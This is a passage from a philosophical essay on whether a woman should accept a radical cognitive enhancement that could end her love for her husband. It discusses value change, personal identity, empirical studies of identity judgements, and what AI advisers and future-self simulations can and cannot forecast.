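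The reversal tests therefore do not address her main reason for refusing, though they may expose bias in some of the others. She could still be biased about the facts. Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to events will last, so she may exaggerate how long she would grieve for her marriage. But she is more afraid that she would not grieve at all, so this bias matters less.

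### Small steps

An anonymous reviewer suggested to Davies that Agar's complaint might apply only to sudden change, because people do not regret two lovers drifting apart over several years in the way they would regret a sudden loss of interest. Davies agrees that slow change has an advantage, because it gives each partner a chance to influence how the other develops. But he does not think slowness is enough to make the loss acceptable.

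Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years they drift apart, until they stay together only to look like a stable family to voters. They do not regret this, and think of their early love as naive. Davies believes that if they could have foreseen the change, they would have had strong reason to resist it, even though it was gradual and they approved of it at the end.

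He seems right, but the example is persuasive partly because their later marriage sounds so bleak. If they instead parted as friends, and each became an excellent minister and saved thousands of lives, the young couple would still have a reason to resist, since they would be losing the same thing. But it would no longer be obvious that they should act on that reason.

Mara could try to avoid the problem by having the procedure in ten small steps, approving of each one both before and after it. Suppose that, by her present values, each step is worth 5 because of the abilities it brings. The loss from growing away from Jonas is 1 after the first step, 4 after the second, 9 after the third and so on, because small differences are much easier to live with than large ones.

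| Steps taken | Gain in ability | Cost to what she now cares about | Total by her present values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

By her present values, Mara should stop after two or three steps. But if her values change with each step, then after the third she will be used to her new distance from Jonas and will see the fourth as she once saw the first, as a gain of 5 and a loss of 1. Once she has taken it, she will not want to go back. She will approve of all ten steps in this way and end up with a life that she would now rate at −50.

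Each of Mara's approvals can be sincere and sensible, but together they do not amount to approval of the whole change, because she judges each step by slightly different values. Unlike the weighted sum, the example does not require her to measure her present and later values on the same scale. At each stage she only has to rank two lives by the values she has then.

If Mara takes this route, she should compare each new step with her starting point as well as with the previous step. Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide what to do next. The pauses will help her notice if something is going wrong by her standards at the time. To notice that those standards have changed, she would need something like the letters the clinic could have asked its recipients to write. She would also have to take her letter seriously when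 she reread it, but after six steps she might take it no more seriously than most people take their teenage diaries.

Mara would also have to decide when to stop. Agar worries that if each enhancement is worth having, there will always be another, and people will never settle into anything like adulthood. Davies replies by comparing enhancement to walking along a beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. Someone who always went a little further would never sit down, but most people could pick a good enough spot and stay there, even though the choice is somewhat arbitrary. This is a good answer for people whose preferences stay the same as they go, but each enhancement might change what Mara considers good enough.

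### Weak transhumanism

Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings far beyond their present limits. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, accepts Agar's case against radically changing an adult, but argues that humanity could still reach radical enhancement by moderate steps over many generations. Each generation would get used to a modest improvement before the next one went further, so nobody would experience a radical change, even though the eventual result would be radical compared with people today.

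Because the improvements accumulate, a child born to unenhanced standards in the tenth generation would need all ten at once. Brennan therefore requires that the effect on any one person be moderate compared with her own baseline, which doctors would measure once she was at least two. To stay within this limit, children would have to receive some of the improvements before birth or in early childhood. Brennan argues that this would not take away a child's values or identity, since she has hardly formed either, and people generally remember nothing from before about the age of three.

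These restrictions rule out Mara's ten steps, because she would go through the whole change as an adult with a husband. They also rule out the clinic's procedure. Brennan says a society should not proceed if the only enhancement available would have radical effects. He makes one exception, for people who refused enhancement while everyone around them accepted it and who later want to catch up. Even then he would want a careful assessment like those for voluntary euthanasia, and he describes such people as choosing to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. The exception does not cover Mara, since only a hundred people are ahead of her.

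The proposal faces the same objection as the ten steps when it is used to defend radical enhancement for humanity. Each generation might approve of its own small improvement even though the first would have been appalled by the last. Brennan concedes that the final generation might feel little connection with unenhanced people. He suspects that if *Homo erectus* had lived only 500 years ago, people's interest in the species would still be mostly anthropological. But he thinks the loss is acceptable because it comes with progress, and because each generation could stop if things were getting worse. However, each generation would judge whether things were getting worse by values that the earlier enhancements had helped to form.

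The objection is even weaker here than against Mara's ten steps, because nobody in Brennan's plan has to stop loving anyone. A woman in the tenth generation would marry a man with a mind much like hers, and neither would have had an earlier life to abandon. People alive now might reasonably be sad that their distant descendants will not care for their music or jokes. That is a reason to go carefully, but a much weaker one than Mara has, because she would be giving up her own husband.

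## Is the enhanced person still the same person, and the same spouse?

Mara can lose her husband through the procedure only if she is still the same person afterward. If the procedure ended her life and replaced her with someone else, Jonas would be a widower and the later standpoint would not be hers. Under P4, both standpoints belong to the same person, which rules this out.

Recipients cannot confirm P4 by insisting that they are the same people as before, because a new person who woke up with all of Mara's memories would also insist on being Mara.

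It is also unclear what P4 means. Someone who asks whether the enhanced woman is still Mara could be asking any of these questions:

- Has Mara survived, or has she ceased to exist?
- Is the enhanced woman continuing the life story that Mara thinks of as her own?
- Does Mara have a self-interested reason to care what happens to her?

### Survival

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, treats survival as a matter of "numerical identity", which means being one and the same thing over time. For example, a car that rusts and gets a new door is still the same car.

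Philosophers disagree about what a person needs to survive. On the biological approach, which DeGrazia favours, a person is a human animal and lasts as long as the animal is alive, even in a permanent coma. Psychological theories require some part of the person's mental life to continue. Derek Parfit looks for connections such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Jeff McMahan thinks a person survives by keeping one or more basic mental capacities, such as consciousness, which could outlast total amnesia.

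Mara seems to survive on all of these theories. She has the same living body after the enhancement. She is still conscious and can still reason, rather better than before. She remembers her earlier life, and DeGrazia expects most of an enhanced person's intentions and attitudes to last.

That expectation is less secure when the enhancement is radical. DeGrazia's example is Darian, an academic who wants a better memory and a couple of hours' less sleep. DeGrazia accepts that an extreme change of personality could leave people unsure how to relate to the "new" person, but says that realistic cases are not so drastic. Mara's change might be that drastic. Even so, her memories would connect her to her earlier life, and many people stop caring about their marriages and divorce without ceasing to exist.

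DeGrazia thinks people often confuse two senses of "identity" here. They reason that enhancement changes a person's identity, that changing someone's identity is terrible, and that enhancement is therefore terrible. The first claim is true if "identity" means a person's picture of herself, but the second is obvious only if it means her existence.

### Merging with a machine

Whether Mara survives may depend more on how the clinic works than on how clever it makes her. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 that sells brain enhancements. One gives the customer a savant's mathematical ability, and another the meditative states of a Zen master. The most ambitious, "Merge", gradually moves all her mental functions to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider set out four views of what a person is, with different implications for the customer.

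| View | What a person is | Does she survive Merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Her body and brain | No, because machine parts replace her brain |
| Dualism | An immaterial mind or soul | Only if her soul stays with the new system |
| Psychological theories | Her memories, beliefs, personality and so on | Perhaps, if enough of them carry over |
| No-self view | An illusion | There was never a self to survive |

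Many advocates of merging think of the mind as a program that could run on any hardware. Turner and Schneider object that a program is an abstract list of instructions, more like an equation than a person, whereas minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender could reply that a mind is a running program, and running programs cause things to happen too. But if a clinic could run Mara's program on one machine, it could presumably run it on two, and the two resulting women could not both be her.

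Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because the theories are so contested that nobody should be confident of surviving Merge. Scientists might be able to find out whether chips support consciousness by replacing small parts of a patient's brain and asking her what she experiences. But experiments are unlikely to show whether Mara survived, because a copy who was not Mara would have her memories and behave just as she does. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make clinics tell customers about this dispute, just as clinics must already disclose a drug's medical risks. They also advise people to supplement healthy brain tissue instead of replacing it.

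Mara's procedure is safe in the sense that the patient who wakes up will be healthy, but that patient may not be Mara. If the clinic replaces her brain with chips, P4 is in serious doubt, and she has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with Jonas. If it improves the brain she has, she probably survives, although Turner and Schneider warn that even a supplement could be too radical a change for her to survive. Suppose, then, that the clinic leaves her brain in place.

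### The same life story

Most people who ask "Who am I?" are asking about what DeGrazia calls "narrative identity", not about whether they have survived. Narrative identity includes a person's most central values, her implicit autobiography, and the people, activities and roles she identifies with. Even getting fit can change it a little, so Mara's procedure would almost certainly change it too.

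The enhanced woman might say, "I was happily married for years, and then I outgrew it." That is sad for Jonas, but she still treats the marriage as part of her own life story. If she says instead that some woman she can barely understand used to be married to him, she is treating it as part of someone else's.

According to Turner and Schneider, the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd hold that a person needs an integrated story of this kind to persist at all, and that people partly construct their own. This makes the story weak evidence that the person has persisted, since an enhanced mind would presumably be very good at constructing one and could make almost any change look like a natural continuation.

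DeGrazia asks what would be wrong with changing someone's narrative identity if she freely consents. He considers several traits that people might think should never be changed, including personality and intelligence. He sees no good reason to put either of these off limits, since people applaud a cynic who tries to become less cynical, and parents routinely try to make their children cleverer. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to forbid the procedure, but it is less useful to Mara, who is still deciding whether to consent. She may be free to give up something central to her life and still lose a great deal by doing it.

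### Reasons to care about the enhanced woman

Mara could survive the procedure and still have less reason than usual to look forward to her life afterward. Parfit popularized the idea that what matters to a person in her own future is psychological connectedness, the extent to which her memories, intentions, values and character carry over. Connectedness can be partial, unlike survival, which is all or nothing.

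Suppose Mara discounts each future by multiplying its utility by its connectedness with her present self, which ranges from 0 to 1. Staying as she is has a utility of 60 and a connectedness of 0.9, since people change a little anyway. The enhanced life has a utility of 90 and a connectedness of c.

Staying: 60 × 0.9 = 54

Procedure: 90 × c

The procedure is worth more than staying only if c is above 0.6. At 0.7 it is worth 63, and Mara should accept. At 0.5 it is worth 45, and she should stay.

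Nobody knows how to measure c. Suppose the procedure preserves all of Mara's memories, two-thirds of her character, half of her intentions and a third of her values. If she counts the four equally, her connectedness is 0.625, and the procedure is slightly better than staying. If she counts values twice, her connectedness drops to about 0.57, and staying is better.

A more basic objection is that this discounts anyone's distant future, enhanced or not. If ordinary life reduces a person's connectedness by 2% each year, only about 45% is left after 40 years. A woman of 30 should then care less than half as much about a toothache at 70 as about the same toothache today, and she would be foolish to save much for retirement. Johnny at ten would have hardly any reason to brush his teeth for the benefit of his adult self, who will no longer share his interest in model aeroplanes.

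A defender might accept this as an account of self-interest and say that neglecting one's older self is wrong in the same way as neglecting another person. But the discount also applies to staying, which weakens Mara's case for refusing. If 40 years of ordinary marriage and work would leave her with an average connectedness of only 0.6, then staying is worth 36, and the procedure is worth more whenever c is above 0.4.

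The discount also gives strange results for suffering. Suppose the procedure would leave the enhanced woman in constant pain. Mara would be right to dread this, and hearing that she would no longer love Jonas by then would be little comfort. Pain would be bad for her whatever her projects were, but connectedness seems to matter much more for goods that depend on what a person cares about. For example, Mara has less reason to look forward to the success of a project that means nothing to her now.

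So she can reasonably discount some of the 90, but she shouldn't apply one discount to everything. She should also avoid discounting twice, since Pettigrew's weights may already be lower for later selves who share fewer of her values.

### What families notice

Psychologists have asked people when someone stops seeming like the same person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The first two diseases affect the mind, and frontotemporal dementia can also change moral behaviour. ALS mainly takes away control of movement.

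According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, 248 relatives, most of them spouses or partners, rated the patient's symptoms, how much the patient had changed on 30 traits, and how much their relationship had suffered. They also answered questions such as whether they still felt they knew who the patient was.

Relatives perceived the greatest change of identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia, followed by those with Alzheimer's disease. General loss of function did not explain the difference. Seeing the patient as a different person was closely associated with changes in the patient's moral traits, and less closely with loss of language. Amnesia, depression and other personality changes had almost no detectable effect. Relatives who saw a greater change of identity also reported more damage to their relationship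 with the patient.

The study measured associations in people who were getting worse, so its findings may not apply to a woman who is getting cleverer. But it suggests that Jonas might cope quite well if Mara took up topology. He would be more likely to feel that she had gone if she became cold or stopped keeping her word.

Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether it matters if a change is for the better. Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. By some accounts, he became so much crueller that friends called him "no longer Gage". Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which either a kind man becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then rated whether he was still the same person, from 1 (strongly agree that he was) to 7 (strongly agree that he was not).

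People were more inclined to see a different person after a change for the worse. The average was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, though, so on the whole people saw even the cruel man as the same person.

This makes it hard to judge the procedure by asking whether Mara would still be herself. People who think the procedure improves her will tend to say she is the same person, and people who think it makes her worse will tend to say she isn't, so their answers partly reflect their opinion of the change. Gage also didn't choose his accident. The *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes a commentary in which Jennifer Rowe wonders whether people would be more willing to see him as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. If so, Mara's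 enthusiasm would make her seem more like herself, even if the procedure had caused it.

### What people are willing to change

People also see some of their traits as more central to who they are than others. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve them. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to their identity, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, Anders Sandberg describes what appears to be this research and says that only 9% were willing to enhance their kindness.

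This reluctance went away when advertisements described a drug as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it. People became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change the others. Mara should perhaps keep this effect of wording in mind when she reads the clinic's brochure.

A later survey did not find the same general reluctance. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) asked 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulation device with no side effects. About half considered using it on themselves and half on other people. Overall, they were as willing to change "core" traits, such as kindness, empathy and mood, as "peripheral" ones, such as memory, concentration and mathematical ability. But they were much more willing to change core traits in others than in themselves.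 Medaglia and colleagues suggest that people may view brain stimulation differently from drugs. The questions also differed, since participants had to imagine a limited supply and some of the uses were repairs after an injury.

Mara's procedure would not trigger this reluctance even in people who have it, because the clinic advertises greater intelligence, and most of the abilities involved are on the peripheral list. She might accept it as readily as a drug for concentration, and find out later that it had changed her feelings about her husband.

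### Why these judgements do not settle the question

None of these studies can show whether Mara survives. When a man says that his wife is "not the same person" since her illness, he usually still regards himself as her husband. He may mean that she has changed terribly, in which case she could still be the same individual. *The moral self and moral duties*, another study of such judgements, acknowledges that its design could not fully separate similarity from identity.

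Tobia points out that his results leave philosophers with a choice. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, then people's intuitions about these cases depend on something irrelevant, and philosophers should trust those intuitions less. If it does matter, philosophers have to explain why the cruel Gage still seems to be his mother's son and to owe the same taxes. The psychologists do not fully agree with one another. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose report three studies in which judgements of identity depended directly on whether a person had kept his purpose, not on his moral character.

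The judgements may still matter a great deal to the marriage. If Jonas comes to feel that he is living with a stranger, showing him that she is numerically identical to his wife will not help much.

### The Russian's promise

Tobia quotes Parfit's story about a wife in a similar position. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is "his corrupted later self".

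In middle age the husband does ask. Parfit says the wife might plausibly think that her husband cannot release her from the promise. She might feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what he now wants would betray the young man she married. Parfit does not claim that there really are two men.

Tobia gave this story to another 140 people. Half of them read a reversed version, in which the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants but later wants them to have it. On the same seven-point scale, the average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. People were more willing to say that the old man who had become generous was the same person and could release his wife from her promise. However, the question combined these two opinions, so nobody could say that he was the same person but that his wife should still keep her promise.

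That seems the most sensible view of the original story. The young man asked for the promise because he expected to change his mind, so it would be worthless if he could cancel it by doing so. His wife can keep the promise without believing that he has died.

The reversed story suggests that loyalty to the earlier self has limits. Suppose the young man hated peasants and made his wife promise to stop him if he ever grew generous. If at fifty he wants to give the land away, she should probably let him. The original promise seems to bind her largely because the peasants are in need and the young man's ideals are decent, and much less because his younger self came first.

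Mara might ask Jonas for a similar promise. If she has set aside money for her sister's care, she could ask him not to let her take it back after the procedure, and he would have good reason to hold her to that. She could also ask him never to agree to a divorce. That promise would be much harder to defend, because keeping it would trap a competent woman in a marriage and could not make her love him. Jonas owes present Mara honesty and serious attention to her requests, but he would also owe the enhanced woman the freedom to run her own life.

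The enhanced woman would have obligations too. If she is Mara, she vowed to stay with Jonas. Her vows may not oblige her to stay for ever, but she would have to answer to him for leaving, and for choosing a procedure that she knew might lead to it. If she says that someone else made the vows, she cannot consistently claim Mara's half of the house.

### When treatment succeeds

A marriage can suffer even when nobody doubts that the patient is still the same person. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) assessed 29 patients before deep brain stimulation surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards, using standard scales and long interviews.

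The treatment worked by medical standards. The patients moved much better, their quality of life improved, and tests found no significant change in their cognition. But their social adjustment did not improve. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work.

These numbers do not show how many of the conflicts the operation caused. Parkinson's disease is itself hard on a marriage, and some of the couples may have been quarrelling for years. Couples in conflict also do not always separate. Still, the study helps show how a successful procedure could hurt a couple without changing either partner's basic values. A wife who has spent ten years as a carer may not know what to do with a husband who can suddenly go out alone, and he may no longer want to be looked after. Jonas and Mara would also have to renegotiate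 their marriage, after a much larger change in what one of them could do. If recipients' marriages ended this way, the divorces are weaker evidence that the procedure replaced the recipients' values.

### Jonas as a witness

Jonas has two advantages in judging what the procedure has done to Mara. He knows what she cared about before it, often in more detail than she could put in a letter, and the procedure has not altered his mind. If enhanced Mara says she never much liked their Sunday walks, he can remember her cancelling a trip to go on one. Families noticed the hypomania of the two Parkinson's patients when the patients did not.

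But Jonas is hardly neutral, because he stands to lose his wife. In the study of patients' families, those who saw the greatest change of identity also reported the most damaged relationships. If Jonas says that "the real Mara" has gone, he may be describing her accurately or only expressing how much he misses her. He could also mistake a good change for a bad one because it is inconvenient for him, as a husband might if his wife stopped apologising for everything and so seemed less like herself.

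Mara can allow for this by asking witnesses specific questions rather than whether recipients are still the same people. The former husbands of recipients could tell her whether their wives still kept promises, visited their parents and laughed at the same jokes. She should give more weight to a husband who speaks against his own interest, such as one whose wife left him but who says she had been unhappy for years and no longer is. A sister or an old friend may know nearly as much and have less at stake. These witnesses can help Mara find out which of her present values would probably survive, but they can't tell her what the enhanced life is worth to the person living it.

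### A say or a veto

Jonas's stake in the decision is a reason to doubt his testimony, but it is also why Mara has to listen to him. She would permanently change his life as well as hers. She should at least tell him before she decides, give him time to think, and hear his objections while they could still change her mind. If she tells him only after the procedure, she wrongs him even if the marriage turns out well.

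This gives Jonas a say. A veto would let him settle the matter whatever her reasons were, and it is difficult to see why marriage should give him that much power over her mind. He could not forbid her to take a degree on the grounds that she might meet cleverer people, even if he had good reason to worry about it. If a spouse's fear of losing his equal were always decisive, a husband could stop his wife from ever becoming cleverer than he is. Mara, likewise, cannot make Jonas have the procedure to keep her company.

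She could give him something closer to a veto by promising not to go ahead without his agreement. She would then need a very good reason to break her word, but the consent the clinic needs should still be hers. Without such a promise, Jonas can tell her that he will not stay married to a woman who has had the procedure. That might sound like blackmail if he said it to get his way, but if it is true, she needs to know before she chooses.

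## What an AI adviser could tell her in advance

Jonas and the recipients' families can tell Mara how the procedure changes people, but not how much the enhanced life would be worth to her. She might ask an AI adviser. An AI adviser is any AI system that a person consults about a choice. It may provide information, forecast what will happen or recommend an option. People already use chatbots this way. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives examples ranging from what to cook to whether to leave a partner.

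### Four kinds of help

An adviser could offer Mara four services, each of which needs different material.

| Service | What Mara might ask | What the adviser would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | How did the recipients' marriages end? | Accounts from recipients and their families |
| Forecasting outcomes | How likely is my marriage to end? | Records of recipients who resembled her |
| Forecasting her later values | What would I care about, and how much would I value my new life? | Evidence of how people like her change |
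| Helping her reason | Do my reasons for refusing hold up? | Her own reasons, and her time |

An AI adviser could save Mara work by finding evidence, though she could in principle find it herself, and she would want to check the results. *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026) describes JobMate, a careers system in which each AI character draws on a story that a real person has published. The original post stays on the screen so that users can compare it with what the character tells them. With a similar system built from the hundred recipients' own accounts, Mara could notice if "we grew apart" had become "I was unhappy for years".

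A forecast of outcomes would help with ordinary uncertainty. Mara already knows what a divorce is and roughly how bad one would be, so she only needs to know how likely it is. But P2 is about what the enhanced life is worth, and to judge that she needs a forecast of her later values. She would then have to decide what to do with that forecast, and the adviser could help her reason about it.

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) describes two proposals for AI that gives moral advice. One kind of adviser works out what the user's stated values imply, and the other questions her, as Socrates might, to make her think harder. An adviser of the first kind that worked properly would recommend staying, by 60 to 40, if Mara gave it her present values, and the procedure, by 90 to 10, if enhanced Mara gave it hers.

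The Socratic kind avoids this problem, but it may still affect what people decide. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers either by talking with the language model GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the model finished less committed to their career plans. That could be good if the plans were bad, but the loss of commitment does not show whether they were.

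### Villiger's argument

Villiger argues that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational. He makes three assumptions:

- The people using the AI are already rational.
- The AI has no biases and draws the right conclusions from whatever relevant data exist.
- Its users can roughly judge how accurate those conclusions are.

These assumptions are generous, so his argument does not depend on the flaws of current chatbots. Mara would have trouble meeting the last one, because no adviser has a track record of forecasting radical enhancement.

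Villiger then distinguishes three types of choice. In an easy choice, a person can rank her options, and AI helps her do so more quickly and accurately. Someone wondering whether to try shellfish, for example, can learn that about 3% of people are allergic to it. In a hard choice, the best options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. His example is choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. A person can settle it by committing herself to a reason for one of them, and talking with AI may suggest a reason that she recognises and adopts.

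In a transformative choice, she cannot work out what one of her options is worth, and Villiger thinks AI cannot do it for her. His argument has four main steps:

1. To predict how much Mara would value the enhanced life, the AI needs data about its value on a scale that she can translate into her own. Such data seem not to exist.
2. The AI cannot avoid this by inferring preferences from people's behaviour, because people facing a transformative choice do not know which option is best for them.
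3. Any prediction would rest either on how other people value the enhanced life or on how Mara values other things. Neither is her own valuation of that life.
4. Even an accurate prediction would leave her a stranger to her later self, and would not show how much her later preferences should count.

To use a recipient's utility, Mara would again need to put it on the same scale as her own. She could do this with two reference points that both women value equally. Suppose a recipient gives a day of migraine 100, an ordinary good day 300 and her enhanced life 500, and Mara gives the migraine 10 and the good day 50. If the two days really are worth the same to both women, a difference of 200 on the recipient's scale equals 40 on Mara's, and the enhanced life is worth 90 on Mara's scale. Villiger doubts that anyone can find such reference points. After a procedure that changes what people value,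 it would be hard to show that even a good day was worth the same as before.

The AI could use verbal ratings instead, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger objects that the steps between ratings may be unequal, that people may understand the words differently, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value. But he also says that ordinary people can choose rationally with approximate information. In Mara's first calculation of the procedure's value, the chance of the worst outcome could have tripled without changing the advice. Rough ratings might therefore be good enough for a choice that many similar people have made. They are less useful to Mara, because the procedure may have changed what recipients mean by "extremely liked".

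Villiger seems right that the recipients' decision to visit the clinic is little evidence of what was best for them, since they knew as little then as Mara does now. Their behaviour since then is more informative. If recipients with plenty of free time never spend any of it with their old friends, an AI could reasonably infer that they no longer much want to. But this would be an inference about their later preferences, and Mara would still have to decide what those should mean to her.

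Villiger's main target here is the "personalized patient preference predictor", which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024. It would predict what an incapacitated patient would want by combining population data with her own emails and posts. Villiger replies that the personal data only place her in a narrower group, so the prediction still relies on other people's values. The number of baby videos a woman watches can't be used to predict how she would value parenthood without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them enjoy parenthood more.

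He is right about how the prediction works, but the objection is weaker than he suggests. A doctor who expects a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure also relies on what happened to other people, but the forecast is still about this patient. Pettigrew's defence of surveys applies here too, since a person can use evidence about others to learn about herself. Villiger asks what she should do if evidence about similar people points one way and her own habits point the other. She could find out which had been the better guide for earlier recipients.

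**The weight of later preferences.** Villiger argues that even if accuracy is all that matters, the choice is still undetermined, because no forecast can settle how much Mara's later preferences should count. This is the strongest part of his case, but a forecast could settle the matter if it showed that Mara would value the enhanced life less, even by her later values, than she now values staying. Suppose she uses Pettigrew's weighted sum, with staying worth 60 and the procedure worth 40 by her present values. If she learns that enhanced Mara would value her life at 90, she still has to decide whether to give her later self a weight above 0.4. But if the forecast is 55, she should stay whatever the weight, because no average of 40 and 55 reaches 60.

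### Simulating whole lives

Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, are more hopeful. A "digital life model" is their name for a hypothetical system that would simulate how a particular person's life might go after a major choice. It would have three parts:

- **A model of the person**, trained on data about her beliefs, values, preferences and personality.
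- **A model of her world**, combining general knowledge of how people and institutions behave with details of her own circumstances.
- **A forecasting method** that runs the two together many times, letting each change the other.

In one run, the simulated Mara might accept a research post abroad, and the simulated Jonas might refuse to move. Her values would shift a little in response, which would affect her next decision. After hundreds of runs, the system would group similar lives, estimate how likely each group was, and describe a typical life from each in the voice of the woman living it.

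Register and colleagues think this could improve on the usual sources of information in three ways. The forecast would be about Mara, not the average recipient. It would be written in something like the first person, which might help her imagine the life. And it would show how her values might change, so she could consider now whether she endorses the change.

They illustrate the last point with a cult. A person may be sure she would be happy as a member, but she already has good reason not to join, because the members' values are incompatible with hers. They contrast her with someone with treatment-resistant depression who is considering a carefully controlled psychedelic experience. She too may come out with different values, but the benefits might be worth it. They say the choice depends on whether she can recognise the later values as a legitimate development of who she already is. This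 is close to the condition that Mara's basic values should change only for reasons she can recognise now. A growing love of mathematics would probably meet that standard, but indifference to Jonas probably would not.

The evidence that anyone could build such a system is indirect. Register and colleagues cite two studies. In one, by Cho and colleagues, language models trained on 60 pieces of conversation predicted people's survey answers with 80% accuracy. In the other, by Starke and colleagues, software predicted people's hypothetical treatment preferences better than most human surrogates did. Both results concern what people think now. Predicting a person's survey answers is much easier than predicting what she will care about after a change that neither she nor anyone like her has been through.

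Register and colleagues acknowledge many difficulties. Small differences early on can send a life in very different directions. A vivid description may still fail to convey what an experience is like. People may treat a forecast as an instruction, or do the opposite to assert their freedom. The training data may favour conventional lives built around careers, money and family.

Register and colleagues expect forecasts about relationships to be less reliable than forecasts about careers, because the outcome depends on two people and the forecast itself can affect how they behave. If the adviser told Jonas that his marriage had a 70% chance of ending, he might start to withdraw from it. They would therefore use the system mainly to identify likely strains in a relationship. That could help Mara and Jonas plan, but it wouldn't tell Mara how much her marriage would matter to her, which is what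 she wanted to know.

It would also be hard to tell whether the forecasts were any good. Register and colleagues compare them to a weather forecast of a 70% chance of rain, which people can assess only over many such forecasts. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that some proposed systems learn from people's guesses about what they would want in imagined situations. If people are bad at predicting their own preferences, testing a system against those guesses is circular. The clinic could instead test its system against what recipients said after the procedure, but P3 gives Mara a reason to doubt what they said.

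### Talking to a future self

Researchers have built much simpler systems in which people talk to an imagined older self. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work with a chatbot that plays the user at age 60. Users aged 18 to 30 described their lives and hopes, a language model wrote a matching backstory, and other software made their photographs look older.

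The final sample had 344 people, of whom 73 chatted with their future selves for 10 to 30 minutes. The rest talked to an ordinary chatbot, answered the questions about their lives without a conversation, or only completed the surveys before and after. On seven-point scales, anxiety fell by an average of 0.68 among people who chatted with their future selves and rose by 0.21 among those who only completed the surveys. The difference in anxiety change between the future-self and ordinary chatbot groups fell just short of statistical significance. People's sense of connection with their future selves rose by 0.42 in the future-self group, compared with 0.06 among those who used the ordinary chatbot and 0.22 among those who only answered the questions. The researchers found no effect on optimism, self-esteem or insight. They took all these measurements immediately afterwards.

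Users felt that their older selves led different lives but had much the same values. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that this may help people see that their core identities can last. But the software built each older self from the user's own hopes. In one example, someone who hoped to teach biology met a retired biology teacher with happy memories of a struggling student who passed. If Mara wrote that she hoped to keep loving Jonas, a system like this would give her an enhanced self who still loved him.

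Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, applied the idea to real decisions. They recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each torn between two options, most often about education, work or where to live. Some talked to an avatar of themselves 30 years older who had taken one of the options, or to two avatars, one for each option. The avatars had an aged version of the participant's face and a clone of their voice. Another group talked to both avatars and to a third, who had taken an option suggested by the system. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way.

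Among people who met an avatar for each of their options, 34.2% changed their preferred choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Among those who met three avatars, 20% chose the system's suggestion, while only 2.7% of the control group moved to an option outside their original two. This difference is not very surprising, because nobody had suggested another option to the control group. People who met a single avatar switched to its option more often than the control group did, but these differences were not statistically significant. Meeting avatars did not reduce people's conflict about the decision or increase their sense of control any more than ordinary reflection did.

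Conversations with the avatars lasted at least seven minutes, while people in the control group could move on whenever they were ready, so some of the effect may have come from spending longer on the decision. The simulated lives were also all happy. According to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the researchers left out bad futures because imagining them can cause distress. This makes the avatars poor advisers for anyone who wants to know what might go wrong.

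Other experiments have varied how the future self appears. Another paper called *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a text chatbot, a voice and a talking avatar. In *Possible You*, a study of 209 people, participants' sense of connection to their future selves depended on how authentic the imagined careers seemed, but a career can seem authentic without being likely.

Neither Pataranutaporn's team nor Poonsiriwong's checked a simulated future against the life that followed. They could hardly have done so yet, since a 25-year-old who took part in 2024 will not be 60 until about 2059. Poonsiriwong's team recorded only what people intended to choose, not what they then did. Both teams warn users that the future may turn out differently. Their experiments show that a simulated future self can change how people feel and what they lean towards, but not that it can predict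 their lives.

### Asking a simulated Mara

An adviser for a real first volunteer would have no data on radically enhanced people. It could extrapolate from students, or from people who have learned to do something difficult, but all of them have minds within the human range.

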